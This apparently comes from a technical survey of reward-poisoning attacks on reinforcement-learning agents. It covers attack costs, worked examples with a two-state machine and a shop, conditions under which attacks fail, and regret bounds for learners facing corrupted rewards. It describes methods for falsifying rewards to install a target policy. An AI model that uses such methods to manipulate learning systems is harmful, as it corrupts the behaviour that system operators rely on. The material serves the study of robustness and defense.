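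These bounds mean that an attacker has to falsify fewer rewards when the learner has lower regret, because the learner stops trying apparently bad actions sooner. The attacker still has to stay in place, because an accurate reading on any later slow step would weaken the effect of the false ones.

For actual algorithms, the guarantee can be uninformative for a very long time. Rakhsha and colleagues use UCRL, a learner that favors actions whose rewards and transitions might still turn out to be good. Its proven regret bound is so loose that, for the two-state machine, an operator could run slow at every step for more than 300 million steps without violating it. The theorem shows that the attack eventually succeeds, but simulations are needed to show how quickly.

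The average cost does not fall to zero if the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate. An operator that mostly runs fast but tries slow in 1% of its choices in Good takes a slow step about once every 200 steps. The attacker's average cost then stays at about 0.18/200 = 0.0009 per step, which is small compared with 0.15. For discounted agents, the extended paper by Rakhsha and colleagues replaces regret with a count of the steps on which the agent takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. The average cost falls to zero only if this count grows more slowly than T.

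*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can also see a discounted Q-learning agent's current value table before choosing each false reward. The attacker leads the agent to one target state at a time and installs the desired action there before moving on. The number of steps the agent takes to learn the target policy then grows only polynomially with the number of states. It can grow exponentially if the false rewards depend only on the current state and action, because an agent that explores by occasional random actions may need exponentially many steps to reach every state. The faster attack needs larger false rewards and works only if the attacker cares about a small number of states. Rakhsha and colleagues use a fixed table of false rewards, but they assume the learner has low regret, which excludes agents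 that explore so poorly.

*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a related difference in the budget attacks need when the learner is a neural network. An attack that changed the reward on every step used up its fixed budget early in training, and the agent then received accurate rewards. An adaptive attack with slightly less than the budget it needed still made the agent choose the target actions most of the time.

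### Changing transitions as well

An attacker may also be able to change what an action does. In inventory control, for example, it could influence demand, which affects how stock levels move from day to day. To install a policy this way, the attacker makes actions the policy doesn't choose lead more often to states with low relative value.

In the two-state machine, raising the chance that a slow step causes wear from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect on the averages as cutting the reward for slow to 0.54. A machine run slow is then in the Good state only five eighths of the time and earns an average of 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 per step. Unlike a false meter reading, this change makes running slow worse in fact while the attack lasts. An operator who runs fast is therefore making the right choice for the altered machine, and the loss of 0.1 per step is relative to the original machine.

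Transition attacks are not always possible. If every action in every state gives the same reward, all policies have the same average reward whatever the transitions are. In the machine example, the slow policy would still average 0.24 even if every slow step caused wear, so changing only the effects of the slow action can never give the fast policy a margin above 0.26.

The extended paper lets the attacker combine both methods and puts a price on each. Changing a reward by x costs C_r × x. Moving a probability q from one next state to another costs C_p × 2q, because one probability falls by q and another rises by q. Moving the probability from a state with a high relative value to one with a low value reduces the action's value by q times the difference. With average reward, transitions are therefore the more efficient thing to change when

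C_r × difference in relative value > 2 × C_p,

ignoring a small correction for the margin. With the paper's prices of C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, cutting the reward for slow by 0.18 costs 0.54, while raising its chance of wear by 0.2 costs 0.40. The difference in relative value between Good and Worn under fast is 1.0, so the rule gives the same answer.

Rakhsha and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the cost of joint attacks, but the lower bound is weak under average reward. An attacker who can change transitions can also slow down mixing, which makes small reward changes more powerful. Each transition probability must keep at least a fraction δ of its original value, so the attacker can't remove transitions altogether. The lower bound is proportional to δ. With δ = 0.0001, the value used in the experiments, the bound for installing fast is about 0.000004, while the attack on wear alone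 costs 0.40.

Joint attacks are also harder to compute. If the attacker alters only non-target actions, the problem splits into a separate convex problem for each action. If it may also alter the target's actions, the problem is not convex, and the paper's method tries many combinations to find a good solution. The joint attacks in its experiments may therefore not have the lowest possible cost.

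### The simulations

The main test task is a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. Each action moves the agent as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to one of the four states at random. Two states give a reward of 0.5 and one gives −0.5, whichever action the agent takes. The researchers varied the reward in the remaining state. The target policy is to go right in every state.

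For planning agents, they varied this reward from −5 to 5 and the margin from 0 to 1, and measured the largest change each attack made. Reward attacks always succeeded, but they cost more as the margin grew. Attacks on transitions alone became impossible above a margin of 0.85. As in the machine example, attacks that could alter the target's own rewards often needed much smaller changes than those that could not. In the extended paper, which used a discount factor of 0.99 for these tests, attacks on both rewards and transitions could cost much less than attacks on either alone.

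For learning agents, the researchers fixed the remaining reward at −2.5 and the margin at 0.1, and ran UCRL 20 times under each attack. They measured the share of steps on which the agent deviated from the target policy and the attack's average cost per step.

| Attack on rewards | What happened to UCRL's actions | What happened to the attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-target rewards change | The agent came to follow the target policy | The average per step kept falling |
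| Any reward may change | The agent was also steered towards the target | The total grew in proportion to time |

The extended paper repeated the test with joint attacks and added a discounted Q-learning agent that explored at a constant rate of 0.001. When the attack changed only non-target actions, deviations and average cost kept falling for UCRL but leveled off for Q-learning. The theory predicts this difference, since only UCRL explores less over time. The two agents differ in both objective and exploration, so the test does not show that average-reward agents have lower attack costs in general.

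Both papers also used a navigation task with nine states and two actions, and the same patterns appeared. On a chain with 100 states, computing the attack took about 0.6 seconds for rewards alone and 273 seconds for the unrestricted joint attack. The researchers did not test learning agents on this chain.

This is very little evidence, from two artificial tasks and one average-reward learner, and the learning tests used only one setting of the rewards and margin. The extended paper reuses the same tasks, so it does not independently confirm the results. The random jumps make both tasks mix quickly, with an overlap α of at least 0.1, so the simulations do not test slow-mixing tasks, where small false rewards can have the largest effect. The researchers measured deviations and attack costs, but not how much true reward the agents lost. They note that their results do not show which learning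 algorithms are most vulnerable, and they leave large and continuous tasks to future work.

There seems to be no published test of reward poisoning on a larger continuing task. The robot tasks and Atari games that Wan and colleagues adapted would be suitable, and the code is public, but the team used them to study resets, discounting and constant offsets. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) poisoned neural-network learners on simulated robots. Changing the rewards on a small fraction of training steps significantly lowered the learned policy's performance in most cases. However, they trained the agents in episodes, and the attacker wanted poor performance rather than a particular policy. They also note that earlier attacks for small tasks do not carry over, because the attacker's optimization problem grows with the number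 of states and actions, which is infinite when states or actions are continuous. Newer theory has moved towards large state spaces, but *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) also studies episodes of a fixed length.

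## When does such an attack fail, and do episodes make it harder?

An attack can fail because of the task itself, however naive the learner is. If false rewards have to stay within the task's normal range, an attacker cannot install every target policy with an average corruption per step that falls towards zero. Dividing the task into episodes does not by itself protect the learner, but it can make a particular attack harder or easier, depending on which later rewards the end of the episode cuts off.

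### Attack costs with and without episodes

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares the cost of attacks in infinite-horizon and episodic learning. The learner's regret is about √T without an attack. Some attackers can also replace the agent's chosen action with another. The table shows the main rows of the comparison, without logarithmic factors.

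| Task | What the attacker changes | Range of observed rewards | Does the attacker know the task? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite horizon | Rewards | Unlimited | Yes | √T |
| Episodic | Rewards | Unlimited | No | √T |
| Episodic | Rewards | 0 to 1 | Yes or no | Impossible for some targets |
| Episodic | Rewards and actions | 0 to 1 | No | √T |

The first row follows from the informed attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, although they do not state it in this form. When false rewards can be any size, the attack cost grows as √T with or without episodes.

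The two attack costs are not directly comparable, because T counts steps in the first row and episodes in the others. A run of 10,000 episodes with 100 steps each has a √T of 100, while a continuing run of the same million steps has a √T of 1,000. The smaller √T does not mean a lower attack cost, because the episodic bound also contains a power of the episode length H, at least H², which is 10,000 here. The bound for the continuing task has hidden factors too, such as the number of states. The comparison therefore shows only that both costs grow more slowly than the length of the run.

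Episodes can even make an attack possible. Xu and colleagues analyze an attacker who adds a fixed amount to randomly chosen rewards, whatever the agent does. Like a constant offset, this can change the best policy only in an episodic task, and only if policies differ in how long their episodes last. The amount must exceed the difference in the policies' total rewards, divided by the product of the difference in their episode lengths and the share of rewards changed. In the earlier example, one policy earned 1 in 5 steps and another earned nothing in 20. An attacker who changes a tenth of the rewards would have to add more than 1/(0.1 × 15), or about 0.67, to each of them. Subtracting the same amount would increase the better policy's advantage.

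### Targets that no bounded reward can install

Limits on observed rewards matter most when the attacker leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged. The attacker must do this on almost all steps for its cost per step to approach zero.

Rangi and colleagues prove that such an attack is sometimes impossible, using a task with two states in which the agent can stay or switch. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and switching always gives 1. An episode lasts two steps, and the target policy is to stay every time. From the first state, this policy yields a total of 0.5. If the agent instead switches and then stays, the attacker can cut the reward for switching to 0, but the agent still gets 0.6 on the second step, which is more than 0.5. The attacker can't change that 0.6 because staying is what the target policy does in the second state.

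This example does not carry over directly to average reward. An agent that always stays never leaves its starting state, so the target would have two different averages. The two-state machine gives an ergodic version if we change its rewards. Suppose a service contract pays 0.9 for every step in Worn, and the attacker's target is now always slow, which pays only 0.1 in Good. Fast is the rival, and all transition probabilities stay the same. If the meter shows x on fast steps, the observed averages are

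slow: 5/6 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.233, fast: x/2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = x/2 + 0.45.

Even at x = 0, fast averages 0.45 and slow averages 0.233. To make slow look better, the attacker would have to show a reading below −0.43 on fast steps, but the meter can only show readings between 0 and 1.

This is because the attacker can take away the immediate reward for a fast step but not the benefit of the state it leads to. Under slow, the relative value of a worn machine is now 1.33 higher than that of a good one. A fast step in Good raises the chance of wear by 0.4, which is worth 0.53, more than the 0.1 reward for slow.

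The same reasoning gives a general test for small ergodic tasks with rewards between 0 and 1. The informed attack must reduce the reward of each non-target action by a certain amount, and it is possible only if none of these reductions exceeds the action's true reward. In the original machine, installing fast required cutting the reward for slow from 0.72 to 0.54, which was within this limit.

A bandit has only one state, so an action cannot lead to a better position. An attacker can therefore make the learner prefer any target action with a mean reward above 0 by showing a reward of 0 for every other action. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target with a mean close to 0 still takes many fake records if the attacker can only add them before the learner starts. The paper's main learner, UCB, adds a bonus to each action's mean that shrinks as the action's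 records accumulate. If the target's mean is well above the lower limit on rewards, a number of fake records proportional to K log T is enough, where K is the number of actions. If the mean is almost at the limit, the number grows as T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3).

Near the limit, the attacker has to add favorable records for the target as well as bad ones for its rivals. Genuine readings gradually dilute the favorable records, so the target keeps only a small lead by the end of the run. The attacker must then give each rival enough bad records to push its bonus below that lead. The mix that requires the fewest fake records puts about two thirds of them on the target.

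### Ways around the limit

In the machine with the service contract, the attacker can still succeed by falsifying rewards that the target policy earns. The attack that changes rewards least shows 0 on fast steps and slightly less than 0.25, instead of 0.9, in Worn. This hurts fast more than slow, because running fast leads to more time in Worn. Once the operator always runs slow, the attack changes the reward by an average of about 1/6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.108 per step, or 108,000 in total over a million steps. The range limit therefore rules out an attack with a small total change, but an attacker willing to falsify the reward on every visit to Worn can still install the policy.

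The other way is to change actions as well as rewards. In the combined attack by Rangi and colleagues, the attacker replaces any non-target action with the target's action and shows the learner a reward of 0. If the operator selected fast, the machine would wear out only as often as under slow, and the meter would read 0. Fast would no longer lead to a better position, and each attempt would lose the 0.1 that slow would have given. The attacker doesn't need to know the transitions or mean rewards, but if the target's reward is very low, the learner has only a weak reason to stop trying other actions.

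Changing actions without changing rewards is not enough. In the two-state example, replacing "switch" with "stay" gives the learner the same total reward as the target, so switching never looks worse than staying.

### How the end of an episode changes the limit

With bounded rewards, the length of an episode can decide whether an attack is possible. In the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues, the target's lead in an episode of H steps, over an agent that switches once and then stays, is at most

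0.25H − 0.6(H − 1) = 0.6 − 0.35H.

The lead is 0.25 for one-step episodes, −0.1 for two-step episodes and −2.9 for ten-step episodes. Longer episodes protect the agent here because they give it more time to collect rewards that the attacker does not change.

Episodes can also make an attack fail. Suppose a shop earns 0.2 a day at normal prices. A sale earns 1 on its first day and 0.9 on its second, followed by four days without customers. Over those six days the sale earns 1.9, compared with 1.2 at normal prices, so holding sales is the better policy. An attacker who wants the shop never to hold a sale can hide the first day's earnings. In a continuing task, the sale then appears to earn 0.9 over six days, less than 1.2, and the attack works. If the shop is judged on two-day episodes that start on a normal day, the sale still appears to earn 0.9 against 0.4, and the attack fails because each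 episode ends before the four days without customers.

### Attackers who must learn the task

Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. The attacker estimates the range of mean rewards from what the learner experiences, then lowers the reward for each non-target action by more than the rest of the episode could make up. If mean rewards lie between 0 and 1 and 99 steps remain, the penalty is about 99. This attack requires only about √(log T) times as much poisoning as an informed one.

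Episodes make an uninformed attack easier in one respect, because the attacker can calculate this penalty from the number of remaining steps. A continuing task has no such number, so the attacker would instead need an upper bound on the span of the target policy's relative values. That span depends on the transitions, which the attacker was trying to avoid learning. For the always-slow policy with the original rewards, the span is 1.2 in the ordinary machine and 120 in the sluggish one.

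The U2 attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* does learn the transitions, by using up some of its victims. It faces a sequence of L learners, each of which spends T steps on the same task. The attacker knows which states and actions exist but not the rewards, the transitions or the learners' algorithms. The attack has two phases:

- **Exploration.** The attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can't know this without trying them. If it neglected one action, it would miss a slightly better coin there, so a learner guaranteed to find a good policy has to try everything. The attacker records the true rewards and transitions as it does so.
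- **Attack.** The attacker works out which tasks fit its records and chooses reductions that install the target in all of them. It moves to this phase once the reductions are close to those of the informed attack.

The number of learners used for exploration grows only with log L, so they become a negligible share of a long sequence. The attacker still has to tamper with almost every step of each one. Rangi and colleagues put the total amount of tampering at about T log L + L√T. For 1,000 learners with a million steps each, this is about 6.9 million for exploration and 1 million for the attack, ignoring constants that can be large. That averages about 0.008 per step over all billion steps.

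U2 requires every policy to have some chance of visiting every state, and each learner to reliably find a near-optimal policy within T steps. Its model has discounted rewards and episodes of limited length, although the comparison by Rangi and colleagues lists it under infinite-horizon learning. U2 also doesn't fit a single continuing run, because after the coin flips the attacker faces the same learner, which has already learned from random rewards. The usual regret guarantees assume that the reward function stays the same, so they don't cover a learner whose rewards change partway through.

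An attack in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* tries to make that switch on a single learner while keeping observed rewards between 0 and 1. It spends about √T episodes steering the learner towards the target policy and collecting data, and then changes to a fixed penalty for non-target actions. The amount of poisoning grows as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 for 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 if it grew as √T. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, a limit on the learner's regret after the switch. It also assumes that the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough. Both assumptions make it weaker evidence than the results for informed attackers.

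### Which linear tasks are open to attack

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* also examines which target policies an informed attacker can install at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and gives an exact condition for linear tasks. In a linear task, d numbers called features describe each combination of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. A task with a separate feature for every combination is a special case.

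Features restrict the attacker because a learner that uses them generalizes from one action to another. Suppose a service recommends films, and the target film is half comedy and half thriller. In a linear model, its predicted rating is halfway between those of a pure comedy and a pure thriller, so no false ratings can make it look better than both.

The condition depends on g, the largest lead that an attacker can give the target's action over every other action in the states the target visits, counting rewards for the rest of the episode. The attacker must leave the target's own rewards unchanged and keep the weights in the false reward function within a size limit. The target is open to an attack that needs little poisoning if and only if g is above zero. Standard software can calculate g because the problem is a convex program.

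For the two-step example by Rangi and colleagues, the paper gives g = −0.1, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6. That figure also depends on keeping observed rewards between 0 and 1, as the paper's definition of a linear task requires. If only the weights were limited, the reward for switching could be negative, and the attack would work.

If g is positive, the argument is the same as for the informed attack. The number of episodes in which the learner departs from the target is at most its regret divided by g, and the attacker changes rewards only in those episodes. This holds for any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T.

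The proof for negative g only needs to show that one learner resists attacks that use few false rewards. That learner is a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear tasks that favors actions whose value is still uncertain. Suppose such an attack made it follow the target in almost every episode. The false rewards would be too few to distort its estimates for the target's actions. Since it still prefers those actions, its estimates would describe a reward function in which the target is at least as good as every alternative, which contradicts a negative g. Such an attack might still succeed against a different learner on the same task.

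The researchers tested the condition on four standard tasks, using a neural network to learn approximate linear descriptions of each. Different training runs gave different descriptions, some with a positive g and some without. For each task they attacked 100 descriptions of each kind for up to 20,000 episodes. The attacker's goals included making the running robot Half-Cheetah run backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill. The table shows how often the outcome matched the prediction.

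| Task | Open to attack: cost growth slowed | Open to attack: target behavior learned | Resistant: cost growth did not slow | Resistant: target behavior not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The match is good, but each of these tasks appears in both groups, so the experiment does not show that any of them is resistant in itself. The groups differed in the learned description. Because the researchers obtained some descriptions by stopping training early, part of the resistance could come from poor descriptions that make any behavior hard to learn.

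The test is also less reliable when g is near zero. The researchers added random errors to the reward weights on artificial tasks. With the largest errors, the prediction stayed the same in at least 98% of the clear cases but only 60% of cases with g between −0.1 and 0.1. Even small errors in the features often reversed the prediction.

### Extending the condition to average reward

The theorem covers only episodes of a fixed length, and there seems to be no published average-reward version. Half of such a result already exists for small ergodic tasks. If every required reward reduction fits within the allowed range, the informed attack by Rakhsha and colleagues succeeds against any average-reward learner with low regret, and the average change it makes per step shrinks over time. Their argument uses the loss in relative value from each non-target action instead of the loss per episode, so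 it needs no horizon. For the machine with the service contract, the counterpart of g is 0.1 − 0.53 = −0.43. The missing half is a proof that a negative counterpart protects some ordinary learner from every attack that makes such small changes.

The episodic proof of that half uses the horizon in two places. It relies on each episode starting afresh, which guarantees that a learner following the target regularly visits all the target's states. In an ergodic continuing task, the stationary distribution could provide the same guarantee, though a slowly mixing task would need a much longer run.

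The harder step is proving that the learner's value estimates become accurate. The proof starts at the last step of the episode, where an action's value is just its reward, and works backwards one step at a time. A continuing task has no last step. The Poisson equation still links rewards to relative values, but the learner has to estimate all the relative values and the average reward together. In *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, Hong, Chae and colleagues (2024) point out the related difficulty that the average-reward Bellman update is not a contraction, so repeating it does not necessarily shrink errors.

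Their own algorithm avoids the difficulty by using a discount factor close to 1, and it achieves a regret of about √T in linear tasks. It could serve as the learner in an average-reward proof, but the proof would need to show how the learner's estimates respond to false rewards, as well as bound its regret.

*A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* notes that cutting the continuing run into artificial episodes gives a worse regret bound. The cuts would not reset the environment, so each block would start where the previous one ended. They could also change whether an attack succeeds. In the shop example, an attack that works in the continuing task fails when every episode lasts two days.

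## How much regret does a limited amount of corruption add?

In an episodic task, false rewards that total C add regret roughly in proportion to C, even if the learner doesn't know C. The published guarantees for continuing tasks are much weaker unless the learner already knows how its actions move it between states. Without that knowledge, they imply a regret bound of order C^(1/3) T^(2/3) over T steps. For the two-state machine, this bound gives no useful limit on regret until the run is quadrillions of steps long.

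### The episodic benchmark

Regret here means lost true reward, and T usually counts episodes in work on episodic tasks. Without corruption, the best possible worst-case regret in these tasks grows as √T. Lykouris and colleagues proved the first bound with corruption, which multiplies √T by C and also includes a C² term. Chen and colleagues improved this to √T + C², and *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then reached √T + C. That paper also lists a bound of √T + C^(1/3) T^(2/3), which Wei and Luo obtained with a method for tasks that change over time.

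The table compares the four bounds for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and dependence on task size, and treats a fully corrupted episode as one unit of C.

| Bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | 2,001,000 |
| √T + C² | 11,000 | 1,001,000 |
| √T + C^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 47,000 | 101,000 |
| √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |

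A learner cannot lose more than a million in these episodes, so the top two bounds are empty for C = 1,000.

All four bounds apply when the attacker can falsify transitions as well as rewards. Reward poisoning alone is easier to resist. Another algorithm by Chen and colleagues already achieves √T + C regret in that case, provided the attacker commits to its changes before seeing the learner's policy.

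In general, no learner can avoid the term C. Suppose one ad pays 1 per view and the other pays 0, with each equally likely to be the better one, and an attacker makes both show 0 for the first C views. The learner cannot tell which ad is better during those views, so it loses C/2 on average. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with a lower bound that matches √T + C.

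Some recent bounds look better than this because they count observed reward, which lets them fall below C. Converting them to true reward can add up to 2C. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) and *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) both give U + √(UC) plus smaller terms, where U is small if the best actions are clearly better than the others. With U = 100 and C = 10,000, the first two terms total 1,100.

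### How the episodic methods use resets

Wei, Dann and Zimmert run several learners side by side, each of which assumes a different corruption budget. A learner that assumes a large budget relies less on its data and learns more slowly, while one that assumes too small a budget can be misled by corrupted data. At the start of every episode, the method draws one learner at random to choose the policy.

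If the smallest assumed budget is 1,024, the learner that assumes it runs in about half of the episodes, the one that assumes 2,048 in a quarter, and the one that assumes 4,096 in an eighth. An attacker who commits before the learner is drawn cannot choose which learner to hit, so each learner receives only its share of the false rewards. Half of 1,024, a quarter of 2,048 and an eighth of 4,096 are all 512, so each learner only has to tolerate about 512 units of corruption to handle the budget it assumes.

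The method also compares the learners' rewards, adjusted for how often each one runs. If a learner with a small assumed budget collects clearly less reward than one with a larger budget, its assumed budget was too low. The method then drops that learner and restarts with the others.

This comparison is fair because every episode starts afresh. In a continuing task, each learner would start in whatever state the previous one left. In the sluggish machine example, a good machine is worth 120 more than a worn one, so a learner that wears out the machine could reduce its successor's reward by 120.

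Lykouris and colleagues also rely on the end of the episode. Their fast learners may visit states that their more robust learners rarely reach, so the robust learners would have no data to check the fast ones there. A robust learner therefore occasionally takes over partway through an episode and acts until it ends, to learn what those states are really worth.

### UCRL and its internal episodes

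For one unbroken stream, the usual starting point is UCRL, the algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer that Rakhsha and colleagues attacked in their simulations. It repeats the following cycle:

- **Estimate.** For every state and action, UCRL averages the rewards and counts the next states. It puts a confidence interval around each estimate, and after N visits the width of the interval is roughly proportional to 1/√N.
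- **Assume the best.** Among all tasks that fit these intervals, it finds the one with the highest possible average reward and adopts the best policy for that task. If the policy disappoints, the new data shrink the intervals and rule out the mistaken assumption.
- **Act.** It follows the policy until the visits to some state-action pair have doubled, and then calculates a new one.

The doubling rule keeps policy changes rare, allowing at most SA log₂(T/SA) in T steps, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. For the machine, the limit is about 72 changes in a million steps.

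Papers on UCRL call the period between two policy changes an episode, but the task does not reset between episodes. The machine may be Good or Worn when the new policy starts.

### Restarts for a changing task

Ortner and colleagues adapted UCRL to tasks whose rewards and transitions change over time. They measure the total change by the variation V, which grows at each step by the largest change in any mean reward plus the largest change in any set of transition probabilities.

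Old data are misleading in a changing task, so their algorithm regularly discards all its estimates and starts again. The i-th phase between restarts lasts about i²/V² steps. With V = 40 and a million steps, the learner restarts about 1,700 times, and even the last phase lasts only about 1,800 steps. The machine stays in its current state when the learner restarts.

A short calculation explains the resulting regret. Suppose the learner splits T steps into N equal phases. Learning from scratch costs about √(T/N) per phase, or √(NT) in total. Changes within the phases cost about VT/N, because each change can mislead the learner for up to T/N steps. The two costs are equal when N = V^(2/3) T^(1/3), and each is then V^(1/3) T^(2/3). The full theorem bounds regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

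74 × V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × D × S × √(A log(16S²AT⁵/δ)),

where D is the diameter.

This version needs how much the task will vary in each phase as an input, which is unrealistic under attack. Ortner and colleagues also analyze a version that needs only an upper limit on the total V. Its regret bound replaces D with the largest diameter of any task formed by averaging transitions from different times, and this diameter can be infinite. Under pure reward poisoning, the transitions never change, so this diameter equals D.

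### From corruption to variation

Corruption makes a fixed task look like a changing one. Let c_t be the largest false change to any state-action pair's mean reward at step t, so that C is the sum of all c_t. Between one step and the next, the observed mean rewards can then change by at most c_t + c_{t+1}. Adding up over the run gives

V ≤ 2C.

Isolated errors reach this limit. If the meter reads 0.4 too high for one step, the observed rewards change by 0.4 and then change back, so V is 0.8. A long burst can have a variation much smaller than its budget. If the meter reads 0.4 too high on fast steps for 10,000 steps, C is 4,000 but V is still only 0.8.

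The restart theorem measures regret in observed reward, against the best policy for the changing observed task. That benchmark earns at least as much observed reward as the truly best policy, and switching to true reward adds at most 2C. Regret in true reward is therefore at most

74 × (2C)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) × D × S × √(A log(16S²AT⁵/δ)) + 2C.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also measures regret in true reward, because most of its bounds already grow at least linearly with the amount of corruption, C.

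For a fixed C, this learner's average reward still approaches the best true average, but the extra regret is much larger than C because the method is designed for tasks whose best policy changes. Its benchmark is the best policy for each version of the observed task, including the false versions. No learner can achieve regret below order V^(1/3) T^(2/3) against this benchmark in the worst case, even in a bandit. That lower bound doesn't apply to a poisoned task, because corruption doesn't change which policy is truly best.

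### Attackers who react to the chosen action

The conversion from C to V assumes that the attacker fixes the false reward for every state-action pair before the agent acts.

The earlier attack shows 0.54 instead of 0.72 on slow steps. If the operator runs slow in 1% of choices in Good, the attacker alters about 5,000 readings in a million steps, by a total of 900. If C is the sum of the largest available change at every step, it is 180,000. The operator loses nearly 100,000 in true reward, which is less than 2C but more than 100 times the total change actually made.

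An attacker who sees the action before choosing the corruption need not have set rewards for the other actions. If the budget counts only the changes actually made, it does not limit V, and the argument fails.

Seeing the action especially helps an attacker when the learner chooses at random, as Di and Gu (2026) explain in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Many such learners correct for rare choices by giving them more weight. If the operator runs slow with probability 0.01, the learner multiplies each slow reading by 100. An attacker who waits for a slow step and changes its reward by 0.4 therefore shifts the weighted total by 40. An attacker who must commit before the draw would need to offer that false reward on about 100 steps to hit one slow step on average, using 40 units of budget.

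Di and Gu avoid these weights and achieve regret of order d√T + dC in linear bandits with d features, assuming the learner knows C. For episodic tasks, Chen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T + C² against an attacker who sees each action.

### What the restart bound says about the machine

An operator who always runs fast loses 0.1 per step, and no policy for the machine does worse in the long run. A regret bound is therefore informative only once it falls below 0.1T. With D = 2, S = 2, A = 2, C = 20 and δ = 0.05, the restart bound does so at

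T ≈ 7.7 × 10¹⁵.

At one step per second, that is about 245 million years. The corresponding bound by Ortner and colleagues for an unchanging task, without restarts, becomes informative after about 210 million steps.

These figures are what the proofs guarantee. The algorithm may learn much faster, because the constants come from worst-case arguments. For example, after 5,000 slow readings in the first 10,000 steps, the confidence interval still extends 0.23 above and below the estimated reward, although the two policies differ by only 0.1 in average reward.

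### Policy gradients in a changing task

UCRL calculates a complete policy from a model of the task. Policy-gradient methods, which are common in practice, adjust the policy a little at each step. Jali, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL*, proved the first regret bound for such a method in changing average-reward tasks. It is of order

√(SA) × V^(1/6) × T^(5/6).

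Their algorithm keeps estimates of the average reward and the relative values, and gradually makes actions with higher estimated values more likely. Constant step sizes make the influence of old rewards fade, and the algorithm periodically restarts from a uniformly random policy to try neglected actions again. The best settings depend on V. With V = 40 and a million steps, the formulas give about 216 restarts and a step size of about 0.03 for the value estimates.

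Ignoring constants and the size of the task, T^(5/6) V^(1/6) is 5.4 times as large as T^(2/3) V^(1/3) for these numbers. Jali and colleagues suspect that the proof is loose. In simulations on an artificial task, their method performed about as well as three established ones, including Ortner and colleagues' algorithm. They also point out that continuing tasks are harder in this respect, because the environment can change after every step, whereas the episodic model keeps it fixed within each episode.

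The bound assumes that every policy mixes quickly in every version of the task. The published algorithm also draws a new random state each time it restarts, which a continuing task would not allow. This should matter little when mixing is fast.

A second version of the algorithm achieves the same order of regret without knowing V. It treats the choice of settings as a bandit problem, trying different step sizes and restart rates and favoring those that earn more reward. Cheung and colleagues had earlier used the same idea in a UCRL-type method for average reward. Wei, Dann and Zimmert give the regret of that earlier method as (1 + C)^(1/4) T^(3/4), which is also far above √T + C.

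### Arbitrary rewards with known transitions

In an older line of work, an adversary can choose a new reward function at every step, with no limit on the total change. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour showed that a learner can still achieve regret of order τ²√(T log A), where τ measures the mixing time, if it knows the transitions and every policy mixes quickly. After each step, the learner must also see the reward that every state-action pair would have given. Their method runs a separate learning algorithm in each state, which gradually favors the actions with higher relative values.

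Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu (2019), in *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards*, reduced the dependence on mixing time to √τ, with an extra factor of log T and a weak dependence on the number of states. Their learner chooses what share of its time to spend on each state-action pair. The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares, so the learner can pick the shares that would have earned the most so far. A penalty keeps the shares from changing abruptly, because the machine takes time to reach a new policy's stationary distribution and an agent that switched constantly would never get there.

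The benchmark in this work is the best fixed policy in hindsight, evaluated on the states it would have visited itself. *Online learning with dynamics* (Bhatia and Sridharan, 2020) uses the term "policy regret" for regret against this benchmark. Even for the two-state machine, the choice of states changes which policy looks better. Always running fast earns 0.5 per step, and the machine is Good half the time. If we evaluated slow on the states that fast visited, it would earn 1/2 × 0.72 = 0.36 and look worse than fast, but it earns 0.6 on the states it would visit itself.

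A further difficulty arises if the attacker would have reacted differently to the other policy. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Non-oblivious Strategic Adversary* (Dinh, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary that looks at the learner's first action and then gives either good or bad rewards forever. A learner that guesses wrong can never recover, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. A limited corruption budget C rules out this adversary, because giving false rewards forever would exceed it. The true rewards also stay the same whatever the attacker does, so they provide a fixed benchmark.

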